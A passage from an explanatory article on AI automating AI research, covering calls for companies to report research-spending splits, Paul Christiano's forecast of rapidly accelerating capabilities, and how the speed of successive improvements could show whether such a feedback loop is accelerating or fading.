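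Better data could narrow the disagreement, but at present the people with the best information about AI-driven AI research work for the companies building it. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Combined with a measure of software progress, those figures would show how far AI labour is replacing the other inputs.

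In the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who devised iterated amplification and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, forecast much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two. He was speaking for himself, not the board. His main reason for the forecast is that AI is starting to automate AI research, as it has already automated mathematics. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster. He also regards the field's progress over the preceding three to six months as a serious warning sign.

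Mathematics is an encouraging precedent for the parts of AI research where results can be clearly scored, but a weaker one for research that depends on long training runs. An agent that thinks 100 times as fast as a person still has to wait for a three-month run to finish.

Christiano's forecast of faster progress within two years doesn't require r to exceed 1, because the jump at automation could produce that progress. The billions of agents he describes depend much more on what happens after the jump. At that scale, λ would have to hold up in teams far larger than anyone has tested, or each agent would have to be so much better than today's that the number hardly mattered. If the jump comes first, developers could tell whether the loop was accelerating or the burst was fading by timing successive improvements of the same size on a fixed stock of chips. The intervals would get shorter in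 the first case and longer in the second.
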